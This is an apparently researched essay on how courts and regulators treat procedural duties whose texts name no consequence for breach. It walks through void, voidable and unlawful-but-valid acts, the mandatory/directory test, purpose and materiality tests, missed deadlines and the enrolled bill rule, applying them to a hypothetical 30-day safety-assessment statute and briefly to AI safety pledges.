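# Procedural duties that name no penalty: the remedies courts and regulators supply, and what they can do for AI safety commitments

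## What it means for a duty to name no consequence

A procedural duty is a legal duty to take a step, such as giving notice, consulting, publishing a report or waiting a set number of days. Constitutions, statutes, regulations and company pledges contain many such duties, and very often the text doesn't specify what happens if someone skips the step. *A decision of consequence*, by barristers at St John's Chambers, notes that this omission is common in English statutes and has caused much litigation. An express sanction is a penalty or other consequence that the lawmaker wrote into the text that creates the duty. An implied remedy is a consequence that a court or regulator attaches to a breach when the text names none.

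Rules for artificial intelligence also impose duties without naming a consequence for breach. Some AI safety duties are set by statute. Others are only promises, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The remedies a court could give for a skipped step, under either kind of duty, depend on doctrines that judges developed in cases about tax assessments, broadcasting standards and blocks of flats.

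### Four questions about one sentence

Suppose a legislature passes a one-line statute: "The agency shall publish a safety assessment 30 days before approving a product." The statute sets no consequence for breach. The agency publishes its assessment on 10 June and approves the product on 1 July, 21 days later. The manufacturer starts selling it. A consumer group that had planned to comment has lost nine days in which to do so.

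The agency had a duty to wait 30 days, and it breached that duty. Whether the approval is still valid is a separate question, as is who may ask a court to rule on any of this. The word "shall" makes the step compulsory, but it does not by itself make an approval granted without that step invalid. In *AGO 96-111* (1996), an advisory opinion, the California Attorney General considered whether police agencies could investigate a complaint against an officer when the complainant had not signed a form that a statute said agencies "shall" require. The Attorney General agreed that the duty was mandatory, found no stated consequence for ignoring it, and concluded that the agency could investigate anyway.

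A recent British case comes close to the invented statute. Tenants in England who want to take over the management of their building must form a company, and the company must invite every eligible tenant who has not joined to take part, at least 14 days before it makes its claim. In the UK Supreme Court's *Avon Freeholds Limited v Cresta Court E RTM Company Limited* (2026), the company had overlooked one tenant, Ms O'Connor, who joined five days after the claim and supported it. The landlord argued that the missed invitation made the whole claim void, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the claim was valid despite the breach. The judges inferred this from the purpose of the requirement and the harm that the breach could do. They reasoned that a claim made on day 13, one day too early, would not have materially prejudiced the landlord or the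 last tenant invited.

The landlord's role in that case raises the question of who may complain, since the duty to invite tenants exists for tenants. Two years earlier, in *A1 Properties (Sunderland) Ltd v Tudor Studios RTM Company Ltd* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered a company's failure to serve its claim on one of several landlords of a student block. The court saw no good reason why someone unaffected by the omission should gain a windfall power to block the process. The consumer group has lost something the 30-day statute was meant to give it, so it has a much stronger claim to be heard than a rival manufacturer that merely wants the product off the shelves.

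### The range of consequences

Legal systems have many responses between doing nothing and imposing a fine. The responses below are in rough order of severity, applied to the 30-day statute.

| Consequence | What it would mean for the early approval |
|---|---|
| No remedy | The breach changes nothing. |
| Declaration | A court states formally that the agency broke the law. The approval stands. |
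| Order to perform the step late | The agency must now publish, or reopen comments for the missing nine days. |
| Sending the decision back | The agency must decide again after proper notice. The approval may or may not stay in force meanwhile. |
| Refusing to enforce | The agency prosecutes the manufacturer for breaching a condition of the approval, and the court will not apply the condition. |
| Voiding the act | The approval has no legal effect, and the product is on sale without one. |
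| Excluding evidence or dismissing a case | A court will not hear evidence that the agency obtained through the breach, or ends the case that rests on it. |
| Damages | The agency compensates a person whom the breach harmed. |
| Fine | The agency or a responsible official pays a penalty. |

The order is rough, because severity depends on who bears the consequence. Voiding the approval hurts the manufacturer, which did not choose the date, more than it hurts the agency that miscounted. A fine on a public agency may do little more than move public money between accounts.

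Courts often let an act stand when the fault is lateness. The California Attorney General collected decisions in which courts had upheld a tax assessment, a wage resolution, a redrawing of electoral districts and several judicial rulings, all made after or outside the time set by law. In the Cresta Court case, the UK Supreme Court preferred a middle course, the discretionary power to order compliance that the statute on tenants' management gives courts. The judges thought this power suited procedural mistakes, which vary almost without limit in seriousness and blame, and that invalidity was "too blunt a tool".

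### Void, voidable, and unlawful but valid

An act is void if it has no legal effect from the outset. It is voidable if it is valid but a court can set it aside at the request of the person wronged by the breach. The UK Supreme Court described the student-block transfer as voidable until a tribunal approved it. If the approval of 1 July is void, every sale the manufacturer has made since then was unauthorised. If it is voidable, the sales were lawful when made, and the approval stands if the consumer group never goes to court.

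Both are forms of invalidity. Courts can also find an act unlawful but valid, in which case they declare the breach and the act keeps its legal effect. The leading authority is the High Court of Australia's *Project Blue Sky v Australian Broadcasting Authority* (1998). The Authority, which regulated television, had made a standard that reserved at least 50 per cent of broadcasting time between 6 a.m. and midnight for Australian programmes. Its statute required it to act consistently with Australia's agreements with other countries, and in one of these Australia had promised New Zealanders equal access to the market. The court held that the Authority had broken the statute but that the standard was still valid.

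The judges reasoned that the Authority already had the power to make standards, and that the clause about foreign agreements only regulated how it used that power. They also considered how invalidity would affect other people. Australia was party to about 900 treaties, many of them vaguely worded, and the same clause covered the Authority's decisions on broadcasting licences. A licence holder could hardly check its licence against every treaty, and ought not to lose it because a court later read one differently.

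The breach still had consequences even though the standard was valid. The High Court of Australia declared the standard unlawful and added that a person with a sufficient interest could, in an appropriate case, get an injunction (a court order to stop) against further action based on it. Calling an act valid therefore mainly protects what people have already done in reliance on it. An injunction is a real remedy against a standard that the regulator applies every day, but it is much less useful against a single approval that was finished on 1 July.

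English lawyers dispute whether unlawful official acts are void or only voidable. *In Defence of Classical Administrative Law* (Elliott and Murray, 2025) argues that they are void from the start, and that a court which quashes one only declares that it was void. The paper relies on a Supreme Court case about orders freezing the assets of suspected terrorists. After losing, the Treasury asked the judges to delay quashing the orders for some weeks so that banks would keep the money frozen until new legislation was ready. Most of the judges refused, reasoning that the orders were already "of no effect in law" and that a delay would suggest otherwise.

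In practice, this affects what a person can argue in an ordinary court. In *Boddington v British Transport Police*, a passenger accused of smoking on a train argued that the operator had no power to ban smoking in every carriage. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected his argument but confirmed that a defendant may raise such a point even before magistrates, who have no power to quash a rule. Elliott and Murray argue that if an unlawful rule stayed valid until a higher court removed it, magistrates would have to convict people under it. Foreign nationals whom the Home Secretary had detained under an unlawful policy would also be unable to claim damages for false imprisonment.

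*The Standard Theory of Administrative Unlawfulness* argues for the rival position, that unlawfulness gives the court a duty to invalidate the act, which may have legal effect until then. A 2022 statute allows English courts to postpone a quashing order or limit its retrospective effect, and in the meantime everyone must treat the act as if the defect had never impaired it. Although this seems at first to support the rival position, Elliott and Murray argue that the wording counts against it, because nobody needs an instruction to treat a valid act as valid. They seem right about the text, but a manufacturer whose approval everyone must treat as valid will probably not care which theory explains it. The Australian category is harder to fit into Elliott and Murray's account, since there the court finds an act unlawful and upholds it in the same judgment.

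### Why lawmakers leave the consequence out

Some gaps in penalties are probably mistakes. In 1988 the Belgian firm Vandemoortele shipped 2,000 tonnes of rapeseed oil to Bangladesh as European food aid, and an engine breakdown made the cargo 59 days late. The regulation let the European Commission keep part of the firm's security deposit for each day of delay. But the Commission had released the deposit before it tried to deduct anything, and a separate rule on failure to deliver covered only delays of more than 60 days. The Commission complained that, on this reading of the rules, shorter delays could go unpunished.

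Legislators may also leave out a penalty as a compromise, because they can agree on the duty but not on the penalty. There is little direct evidence for this, but the High Court of Australia has made a related point about treaties. It said that their language is often vague because the states had to compromise, so their provisions read more like goals than rules.

Or the lawmaker may expect political pressure from ministers, legislators and the press to make the agency comply. The Australian case is a discouraging example. In December 1992 the responsible minister wrote to the Authority's chair that the television standard then in force might breach the agreement with New Zealand, and that he hoped the Authority would reconsider it quickly. Three years later the Authority adopted a new standard with substantially the same provisions.

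A lawmaker may also want to state a norm and nothing more. Roman lawyers called a statute a *lex imperfecta* if it forbade or discouraged conduct without punishing it or voiding the result. McGinn (2015) argues in *The Expressive Function of Law and the Lex Imperfecta* that the Romans successfully used such laws to shape what people thought acceptable.

A court that fills the gap may be finishing the lawmaker's job if the gap is an oversight, but if it is a compromise, the court gives one side something it could not win in the legislature. Judges can rarely tell which it is. The California Attorney General reviewed the legislative history of the complaint form in detail and found nothing to suggest that an unsigned form ended the power to investigate. The UK Supreme Court had more evidence in the Cresta Court case: a consultation paper, explanatory notes, and the fact that the statute referred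 to validity elsewhere but not here.

### Should a court fill the gap?

One view is that a duty without a remedy is no duty at all. An agency that loses nothing by approving products on day 21 will do so whenever it is busy, and the 30 days will then fail to protect the people they were meant to protect. Elliott and Murray make a constitutional version of this argument. They say that under the rule of law, a person burdened by an official act must be able to object that it was unlawful, wherever the question comes up.

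The argument's strength depends on what else a court can do. The UK Supreme Court could deny that its ruling made the tenants' rules unenforceable because the same statute included a power to order compliance. The invented statute has no such power. If a court applying it will neither void the approval nor order anything, compliance depends on the agency's good will.

The opposing view is that lawmakers should be the ones to choose sanctions. The California Attorney General asked whether one may add a penalty "under the guise of statutory interpretation", and cited the rule that courts have no more liberty to add provisions than to ignore them. He also cited *French v. Edwards*, an 1872 U.S. Supreme Court decision, for the idea that many procedural rules exist to keep official business orderly. Breaking such a rule does not usually invalidate the official's act, unless the text also forbids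 acting in any other way or at any other time. An invented sanction can also harm bystanders, as the Australian judges feared for licence holders.

This argument is persuasive about penalties but less so about validity. Once the consumer group sues and the manufacturer relies on its approval, the court has to decide whether the approval is valid. The legislature did not specify either outcome, so even leaving the approval in place means interpreting the statute.

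### Why courts can imply invalidity but cannot invent a fine

An agency has only the powers that the law gives it. If the 30-day statute means "the agency may approve a product once 30 days have passed", then the agency had no power to approve anything on day 21, and a court that holds the approval void adds nothing to the text. Chief Justice Brennan, writing separately in *Project Blue Sky*, said that an exercise of power in breach of the rule governing it is invalid "since there is no power to support it", a line the Federal Court of Australia later quoted. A court may equally read the 30 days as an instruction on how to use a power the agency already has. That reading also adds nothing to the text, and under it the approval remains valid.

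A fine cannot be derived from the text in that way. Somebody has to decide the amount, who pays it and the procedure for imposing it, and a bare "shall" specifies none of these. When the European Commission had no deposit left to draw on, it deducted ECU 56,463 from the price it owed for the rapeseed oil. The Court of Justice annulled the deduction in *Vandemoortele NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1990). It held that even a penalty outside criminal law needs a "clear and unambiguous legal basis", and that the Commission's worry about unpunished delays could not replace one.

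The rule for crimes is older and stricter. In the 1790s, many American federal judges assumed that they could punish offences that no statute had created, such as bribing a federal officer, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *U.S. v. Hudson and Goodwin*. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view in *United States v. Hudson* (1812), holding that Congress must first create the crime, set the penalty and give a court jurisdiction. Since 1953, Canada has barred convictions for judge-made offences except contempt of court. Roach's *Codification of the Criminal Act* connects this bar to the ideal that the state should punish people only under law fixed in advance.

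Damages fall in between. A court can award them without a penalty clause if the breach leaves an official without a defence to an ordinary legal wrong. For example, a person held under a void detention policy can sue for false imprisonment. An approval given nine days early will seldom fit an existing wrong as clearly.

A legislature can also set a default penalty for all its statutes at once. Under section 126 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2019), a person who intentionally and without lawful excuse does what a federal Act forbids, or omits what it requires, commits an offence carrying up to two years in prison, unless the law expressly provides another punishment. A witness before a parliamentary committee called this a "generic sanction" (openparliament.ca, 2006). Under that wording, a Canadian official who knowingly approved a product on day 21 could face prosecution,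 but one who miscounted the days would not. Whether the approval was still valid would be a separate question.

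## Reading a consequence into a silent statute

Whether the approval of 1 July is valid depends on what the legislature meant to happen if the agency ignored the 30 days, and the legislature didn't specify this. Many American state courts answer by classifying procedural rules as mandatory or directory. Courts in Australia and the United Kingdom used to do the same, but they now ask more directly whether the legislature intended a breach to invalidate the official action.

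### Mandatory and directory rules

In this technical sense, a rule is mandatory if breaching it voids the official act, and directory if the act remains valid despite the breach. Officials have to obey both kinds. The terms are confusing because lawyers also use "mandatory" to mean compulsory, as the California Attorney General did in his opinion on the complaint form.

Kansas courts show how the test works. In *State of Kansas v. Nathan T. Moses* (Kansas Court of Appeals, 2007), prosecutors charged Moses with forgery and marijuana possession, then signed a diversion agreement with him, which suspended the prosecution for as long as he kept to agreed conditions. Moses broke them, and a judge convicted him on facts he had accepted in the agreement. A Kansas statute required such agreements to "include specifically" a waiver of several rights, among them the right to a preliminary hearing,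 where a judge checks that the evidence justifies a trial. His agreement did not include that waiver, and the statute set no consequence for omitting it.

The court looked for two signs that a rule is mandatory. One is negative words, such as a ban on acting in any other way or at any other time. The other is a stated penalty or other consequence, which a silent statute lacks by definition. Both signs reflect a broader test. A rule is mandatory if strict compliance is essential to preserve the rights of the people affected, and directory if it only sets a method and a time so that public business runs in good order.

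The Kansas statute had neither negative words nor a penalty. The court still held the rule mandatory, because the waiver concerned a defendant's constitutional rights and no enforceable agreement could exist without it. The agreement was invalid, so the court reversed the convictions that rested on it. In earlier cases, Kansas courts had been willing to save a diversion agreement by deleting an unlawful term, but deleting a term could not supply the missing waiver.

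Two years earlier, the same court, the Kansas Court of Appeals, had reached the opposite result in *Cutler v. Sosinski* (2005). Lucy Cutler had asked for a panel of doctors to review her medical treatment. A statute required the panel to support its written opinion with references to published literature. The panel cleared her doctor and cited nothing, explaining that the case raised too many medical issues. The court called the requirement directory because it contained no negative words and stated no consequence, and because Cutler did not need the references to protect her rights. The panel's opinion did not bind her, and she could still sue.

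### Labels that restate the result

Both Kansas decisions are defensible, since Moses had lost a protection in a criminal case and Cutler had lost some footnotes. But only the question about rights explains the different outcomes. The court counted the missing penalty and the missing negative words against Cutler, but set aside the same two gaps in Moses's statute. It seems to have decided first whether the breach was serious enough to undo the act, and then picked the label that matched.

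In the Maryland Court of Special Appeals' *Harvey v. State* (1982), a court had found Reginald Harvey not guilty of assault by reason of insanity and committed him for examination. The statute required the examination within 20 days and a hearing within 30. The health department lost the order for about five months. Harvey asked for release, and a hearing officer recommended it.

The court wrote that under its older decisions it would have had no difficulty calling the time limits directory and refusing to release Harvey from hospital. It preferred a newer approach from the state's highest court, under which every "shall" is mandatory and the sanction is a separate question. To decide the sanction, it looked at the statute's purpose and the absence of a penalty, the same two factors it had previously used to decide whether a duty was mandatory or directory. It accepted Harvey's argument that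 the time limits were mandatory but still refused to release him.

The Maryland judges were at least more candid, since their approach required them to explain why release was the wrong remedy. They thought that freeing someone who might be dangerous would put the public at risk because of an administrative failure. But they offered Harvey no other remedy for the five months.

In *Project Blue Sky*, its 1998 decision on the television quota, the High Court of Australia made the general criticism that calling a rule mandatory or directory "records a result which has been reached on other grounds". The court also rejected a refinement under which an act done in breach of a directory rule is valid only if the official substantially complied with the rule. Courts had upheld many acts without substantial compliance, and partial compliance with some rules is impossible.

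### Asking what the legislature intended

The replacement test has older roots in *Montreal Street Railway Co v Normandin* (1917), an appeal to the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal. The railway had lost a jury trial and argued that the verdict was void because officials had not revised the jury lists as a Quebec statute required. The Privy Council upheld the verdict. The judges still used the word "directory" but reasoned from consequences. Voiding verdicts for this reason would cause serious inconvenience or injustice to people who had no control over the officials and would not advance the legislature's main aim. The state could still punish the officials for neglecting their duty.

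In *Project Blue Sky* the High Court of Australia turned this reasoning into a general test. A court asks whether the legislature meant acts that breach the rule to be invalid, and looks for the answer in the statute's language, its subject and aims, and the consequences of holding every such act void. The broadcasting regulator's duty to respect treaties was listed with duties to follow government policies, some of which nobody had to publish. The judges reasoned that people can reasonably disagree about whether a decision follows a policy, so a direction to follow one usually concerns how an agency runs its affairs and does not affect whether its acts are valid. This was one reason they held the television quota unlawful but valid.

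The House of Lords took a similar approach in *Regina v Soneji; Regina v Bullen* (2005). The case concerned confiscation orders, which take the proceeds of crime from a convicted person. A judge made the orders after a six-month limit had expired. The Court of Appeal quashed them, but the Lords restored them. Lord Steyn wrote that a court should ask whether Parliament "can fairly be taken to have intended total invalidity". He reasoned that the delay had done the two men little harm, and that the public had a strong interest in not letting offenders keep their gains because of an honest mistake about timing.

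The UK Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a later confiscation statute in *R v Guraj* (2016). The statute bars courts from quashing a confiscation order solely because of a procedural defect in postponing it, but removes that protection if the judge has already imposed certain other orders, such as a fine. As the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains, Mr Guraj's lawyers persuaded the Court of Appeal that an order outside the protection must be invalid. The Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the order. In the court's view, when the protection is lost, the judge must still ask whether Parliament intended the defect to invalidate the order.

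The student-block case, *A1 Properties* (2024), contains the fullest British statement of the test. Investors held the flats in the Leicester building on long leases and formed a company to take over its management. The company sent its claim to the freeholder and the existing managers but overlooked A1 Properties, which held the common room, laundry, reception and gym on 999-year leases. The statute required the company to notify every landlord but set no consequence for missing one.

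The UK Supreme Court asked which consequence "best fits the structure as a whole". Under this statute, that depended on whether the omission had deprived someone of a significant opportunity to object to the transfer. A1 Properties had not lost such an opportunity, because it had joined the tribunal proceedings and could raise there any objection it could have raised after receiving a notice. The tribunal had also found the scheme compliant. The judges saw no reason to void the transfer because a landlord had missed a "valueless opportunity to make a hopeless objection".

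The Supreme Court still treated notice as important. It rejected the reasoning in an earlier Court of Appeal decision, which had suggested that a company could safely overlook a landlord with no management role. It presumed that Parliament does not want people to lose property or contractual rights without a fair chance to object.

The Australian court asks what would happen if every act in breach of the rule were void, so its answer applies to every breach of that rule. The British court also considers the particular breach and the harm it did, so whether a claim that omits a landlord survives may depend on which landlord was omitted.

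### Materiality in Australian law

Australian courts look at the individual case at a second stage. Even if the legislature intended breaches of a rule to void decisions, a court will normally uphold a decision unless the breach was material. As AUSPUBLAW's *What If?* explains, a challenger must show a realistic possibility that the decision could have been different without the error. US courts apply a similar test under the doctrine of harmless error.

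The leading case is the High Court of Australia's *LPDT v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2024). A foreign national's visa was automatically cancelled because he had gone to prison, and he asked the government to reverse the cancellation. The migration statute required decision-makers to follow Direction 90, a ministerial instruction that set out what they had to weigh. The tribunal that reviewed his case failed to follow it and refused his request. A lower appeal court found the error but thought it immaterial. The High Court unanimously disagreed and ordered the tribunal to decide again.

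The "realistic possibility" test is fairly easy to meet, especially when a tribunal has balanced several considerations, because a judge can rarely be sure that correcting its treatment of one would have left the balance unchanged. The Federal Court of Australia has since held that an unfair step on one issue was material where the challenger argued that a fair step might have changed the answer on another.

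Some errors need no such showing. CommBar Matters' *Materiality and jurisdictional error* reports an earlier High Court decision in which the judges treated bias and unreasonableness as material by nature. For other errors, the challenger had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, facts from which a court could conclude that a different decision was possible. This can be hard for someone who never received a document or a hearing and may not know what it would have revealed.

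### Officials who miss a deadline

The US Supreme Court has dealt with the most common form of the problem, a statute that orders officials to act by a certain date but sets no consequence for lateness. In modern cases, the Court has nearly always let the late action stand.

In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Secretary of Labor had 120 days to decide whether a county had misspent federal job-training money. He missed the deadline, and the county argued that he could no longer recover the money. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the word "shall" was not enough to remove the Secretary's power, especially when public money was at stake, and noted that anyone who wanted a quicker decision could sue to compel one.

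In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the federal government sued to take a house in Hawaii about four and a half years after police found marijuana there. The applicable customs statutes required officers to report violations "immediately" and the Attorney General to begin proceedings "forthwith". The Supreme Court held that these duties served the government's interest in collecting revenue quickly, while a separate five-year time limit, which the government had met, protected owners. It added that when Congress sets a deadline without a consequence, federal courts will not ordinarily impose a coercive sanction of their own.

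Coal companies tested that principle in *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal Co.* (2003). Congress had given the Commissioner of Social Security until 1 October 1993 to assign retired miners to coal companies, which would then pay for their health benefits. The Commissioner made thousands of assignments after that date. The companies argued that these were void, but a majority of the Supreme Court upheld them. The majority thought Congress had set the date to make the Commissioner work quickly, and that Congress cared more about matching miners with the right companies than about ending the assignments on time.

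Justice Scalia dissented, joined by two colleagues. He argued that if Congress gives an official power until a certain date, the power ends on that date, so a court that voids a late act adds no sanction to the statute. The majority's answer depends on reading the date as an instruction to act promptly. That reading is plausible for a task Congress wanted finished, but less so for an emergency power Congress meant to expire.

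In *Dolan v. United States* (2010), a judge had 90 days after sentencing to set the compensation an offender owed his victim, and took much longer. The Supreme Court upheld the compensation order five to four. The deadline mainly benefited victims, so cancelling the order would have hurt the people the deadline was supposed to help. The judge had also made clear within the 90 days that he would order compensation, leaving only the amount undecided.

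*McIntosh v. United States* (2024) extended this approach to a rule requiring judges to enter a preliminary forfeiture order before sentencing. The trial judge had not done so, and the defendant argued that the government had lost its claim to his property. The court unanimously held that the judge could still order forfeiture. The defendant could challenge the error on appeal, subject to the ordinary harmless-error rules.

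These cases share a practical reason for tolerating lateness. A legislature usually sets a deadline because it wants something done, and voiding the late act ensures that it never gets done properly. The harm also tends to fall on people who did not cause the delay, such as taxpayers, retired miners or crime victims. And while an agency can later hold a hearing that it forgot, it cannot meet a deadline that has already passed.

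This approach gives officials little reason to hurry. A lawsuit to compel action helps only if someone knows about the delay, has the money to sue and wants the official to act. Pierce County did not want a decision any sooner, and a person may be glad if the government never files its case to take their property.

### The 97 days in Illinois

The Illinois Appellate Court's decision in *People v. Four Thousand Eight Hundred Fifty Dollars ($4,850) United States Currency* (2011) shows when a missed deadline does end the government's case. In April 2007, police searched Deeandre Woodland's home and seized the money as suspected drug proceeds. A statute gave the police 52 days to notify the prosecutor and gave the prosecutor another 45 days to notify the owner, but it attached no consequence to either deadline. Woodland's notice came after 134 days, 37 days beyond the combined limit.

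Illinois courts presume that a procedural command to an official is directory. A challenger can overcome the presumption by pointing to negative language or showing that a directory reading would generally injure the right the rule protects. Woodland had no negative language to rely on, so the court asked what the deadlines were for.

The court found that they softened an unusually harsh procedure. The state may take a person's property first and hold a hearing afterwards, so the owner has a right to a reasonably prompt hearing. The court relied on the part of *French v. Edwards* that protects the citizen, under which officials' acts are invalid unless they follow procedures meant "to prevent a sacrifice of his property". It also drew on an 1868 treatise in which Thomas Cooley asked whether anyone would lose an advantage, right or benefit if a court treated the rule as directory. Cooley objected,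 however, to treating constitutional rules as directory.

The state replied that the delay had not harmed Woodland, who had filed his claim on time. The court answered that being without one's money is itself a harm, and that the legislature had already decided how much delay was reasonable. It also asked whether ignoring the deadline would *generally* injure owners, so Woodland did not need to prove a special loss, and the state lost its claim to the money.

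The court distinguished the Hawaiian house case, which had looked like a strong precedent for the state, especially since the Illinois legislature wanted courts to follow federal interpretations of a similar federal statute. In that case, the federal government had not taken the house before it sued, so Good had kept his home during the years of delay. The Illinois deadlines applied only after a seizure, so the state held the owner's money while they ran.

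This distinction is more useful than the court's labels for it. Lateness is easier to excuse when an official is slow to provide something the public needs than when the official is already holding a person or their property and is slow to justify it. Harvey's case fits this pattern badly, because Maryland kept him in hospital throughout the delay. The Maryland judges may have cared more about the danger of releasing him than about the purpose of the time limits.

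### The 30-day statute under both tests

A hypothetical statute says, "The agency shall publish a safety assessment 30 days before approving a product." In the first scenario, the agency publishes the assessment 21 days before approval. In the second, it approves the product without making an assessment.

Under the older test, the early approval would probably survive, because the sentence has no negative words and names no penalty. "Shall not approve a product until 30 days after publishing an assessment" means almost the same thing but would count as negative language. The consumer group could argue that the 30 days protect its right to study the assessment. A Kansas court might answer that the statute gives the group no express right to comment, and that the period only fixes a time for official business. The rule would then be directory.

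This causes trouble in the second version, because the label applies to the rule. If the sentence is directory, an approval with no assessment should stand as well, and few judges would be comfortable with that. They could call the assessment mandatory and the 30 days directory, or they could revive the idea of substantial compliance and say that 21 days was close enough but no assessment was not. Either solution is sensible, but the judge has to weigh the seriousness of the breach before choosing a label.

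The purpose test handles the first version more directly. The 30-day requirement is probably meant to let people learn about a product's risks before it goes on sale, and 21 days achieves most of that. The manufacturer and its customers have also relied on the approval. But nine missing days is a much larger shortfall than the single day that the UK Supreme Court was ready to overlook in the Cresta Court case, so a British court would want to know what the consumer group would have done with them. The group would have a good argument for setting the approval aside if it had test results showing that the product catches fire and needed another week to submit them, but a weak one if it would only have repeated comments that the agency had already read.

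The American deadline cases help the agency less than they seem to. Congress set those deadlines to make officials act sooner, and voiding a late action would have deprived the public of what it was waiting for. The 30-day period, by contrast, makes the agency wait. If a court voids the approval, the agency can wait the full 30 days and approve the product again. The public then gets time to read the assessment and still gets the product. A court that cited *Brock* for the principle that timing rules never affect validity would miss this difference.

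In the second version, the purpose test strongly favours invalidity. Without an assessment, nobody outside the agency learns about the risks. The manufacturer also has less reason to complain than the Australian broadcasters did, because it can easily check whether the agency published an assessment. Australia's materiality requirement would probably not save the approval. Nobody knows what the missing assessment would have shown, so the agency would struggle to deny a realistic possibility that an assessment would have changed the decision.

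Even here, the answer could depend on what has happened since the approval. If the product is a medicine that thousands of patients now take, a court applying the test in *Project Blue Sky* would have to consider how voiding such approvals would affect people like them. A British court could treat the approval as voidable rather than void.

### Is the purpose test too unpredictable?

One objection is that nobody can know in advance what a court will decide. The High Court of Australia admitted much of this when it created the test, writing that a finding about legislative purpose "often reflects a contestable judgment" and that the cases contain no decisive rule and no ranking of the factors.

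These cases give the objection some support. Three courts considered the Australian television quota and gave three different answers. The trial judge held it invalid so far as it conflicted with the New Zealand agreement. Most of the appeal judges upheld it because they thought the power to set Australian quotas overrode the duty to respect treaties. The High Court found a breach but still upheld the quota. In England, the Court of Appeal voided the confiscation orders in *Soneji* and *Guraj* and the tenants' claim in the Cresta Court case, and a higher court reversed each decision. According to Administrative Law Matters' *New Material*, the judges of Australia's High Court were also at times "squarely at odds" about the meaning of materiality before they agreed on a joint statement in *LPDT*.

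This uncertainty makes it harder for people to obey the law or rely on it. Landmark Chambers' *Supreme Court hands down significant judgment on statutory interpretation* (2024) describes the question as arising frequently in every area of law. British consumer-credit law, for instance, requires a lender to get a court order before it enforces certain mortgages. An article in the New Law Journal argues that, on the approach in *A1 Properties*, enforcement without an order is void. But no court has settled the point, and the article calls for a ruling so that lenders know what to do.

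Still, the older test does not seem much more predictable. The Kansas court used the same signs to reach opposite answers within two years. Maryland's court reached a result under one label that it said it could have reached under the other. If judges can override the signs whenever someone's rights are at stake, a lawyer has to predict the same judgment with a list of signs as with an open question about purpose.

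The reversals also make the problem look worse than it is. Cases reach a country's highest court because good lawyers disagree about them, and easier disputes end earlier. Even *A1 Properties*, which was important enough to skip the Court of Appeal, produced the same result at all three levels. A lawyer can predict fairly safely that late decisions will usually survive if the public still needs them, and that people unaffected by the breach will usually find it hard to exploit. Prediction is much harder when an agency performs most of a step, or when the breach hurts one person but invalidity would hurt many others.

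A strict rule that every breach voids the act would make outcomes easier to predict. English law had moved some way towards this for property notices. Tanfield Chambers' *Supreme Court judgment in A1 Properties (Sunderland) v Tudor Studios RTM Co* (2024) reports that the Supreme Court partly overruled stricter guidance that the Court of Appeal had given in 2015. Under a strict rule, one forgotten letter can defeat the owners of more than 200 studios, even if the person who should have received it had nothing useful to say. Predictability does not seem to justify that result in most cases, though it may where a step is simple to perform and skipping it has grave consequences.

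Some uncertainty may even help prevent a breach. If the agency cannot be sure that an approval on day 21 will survive, it has a reason to wait until day 30, and so does a manufacturer about to spend money on a factory. A legislature that wants more certainty can write the consequence into the statute, but it has to draft carefully. Parliament tried this with confiscation orders, and the Supreme Court still had to rule on the exception Parliament added.

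## Laws passed by the wrong procedure

Legislatures have procedural duties too. A constitution may require a minimum number of members to be present, a two-thirds majority, a pause between two votes or a chance for the public to comment. Often it doesn't specify what happens to a law if the legislature doesn't meet the requirement.

Anyone who asks a court to disregard a law because the legislature skipped a required step must prove the omission with evidence the court is willing to consider. They must also persuade the court that the omission makes the law invalid, since a court may accept that the legislature broke the rule and still uphold the law. In Britain and the United States, challengers have mostly failed to prove the omission, so they never reached the question of validity.

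### The enrolled bill rule

When both houses of the US Congress have passed a bill, their presiding officers sign a final copy, called the enrolled bill, and send it to the President. Under the enrolled bill rule, courts treat those signatures as conclusive proof that Congress passed that text.

The US Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Field v. Clark* (1892). Marshall Field & Company and other importers challenged duties under the Tariff Act of 1890. They argued that the signed copy left out a section both houses had passed, so Congress had never passed the text that the President signed and the whole Act was void. The Court refused to let them prove the omission from the journals of either house, committee reports or other official documents, as federal appeals judge Graves explains in *State of Texas v. Bondi* (2025).

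The Court reasoned that judges owe respect to a coequal branch that has certified its own act, and that people need to know which statutes are in force but can't check the journals behind each one. It also thought it worse to let a statute's validity depend on journals kept by junior officials than to accept an occasional error. The importers warned that two presiding officers could conspire to make a law that Congress had never passed, but the Court thought this too remote to worry about.

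Clerks can produce the same result by accident. In the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, the Senate voted to limit Medicare's rental payments for certain medical equipment to 13 months. A clerk sent the House a version with 36 months, and the House passed it. The presiding officers and the President then signed a copy with 13 months. The Constitution requires both houses to pass the same bill, and they hadn't. When the consumer group Public Citizen sued, the federal appeals court in Washington applied the enrolled bill rule and did not rule on the constitutional objection.

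British courts have an older version of the rule. In a railway dispute of 1842, Lord Campbell said that a court can only look at the parliamentary roll, the official record of statutes. If the roll shows that a bill passed both Houses and received royal assent, the court may not ask how it was passed. Swinton (1976), in *Challenging the Validity of an Act of Parliament*, points out that this remark was unnecessary to the decision, because the railway's opponent had already dropped his complaint about the procedure. She also notes that Parliament has sometimes passed new legislation to repair an Act that was passed by a defective procedure. Parliament would have had little reason to do so if entry on the roll cured every defect.

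Swinton points out that in Canada the official copy records that the Commons and the Senate passed the bill, but not how many members voted for it or how many readings it had. If a statute required a two-thirds majority and courts looked only at the official copy, nobody could prove that the majority was missing, so the requirement would be unenforceable.

Bar-Siman-Tov's *Separating Law-Making from Sausage-Making* (2011) is the fullest American attack on the rule. He argues that it gives two presiding officers part of Congress's lawmaking power and part of the courts' power to decide whether a bill became law. He also traces the rule to the English idea of parliamentary supremacy, which has no place under a constitution meant to bind the legislature. The Court's practical argument has also weakened as record-keeping has improved, because a judge in 1892 could reasonably distrust a handwritten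 journal, but video and electronic voting records are much harder to dismiss.

### When nobody disputes the facts

The Supreme Court seemed to narrow the rule in *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990). A man convicted of immigration offences had to pay a small charge into a fund for crime victims. He argued that the charge was a tax and that the bill had started in the Senate, although the Constitution requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House. The Court considered his argument but rejected it because it did not think this was such a bill.

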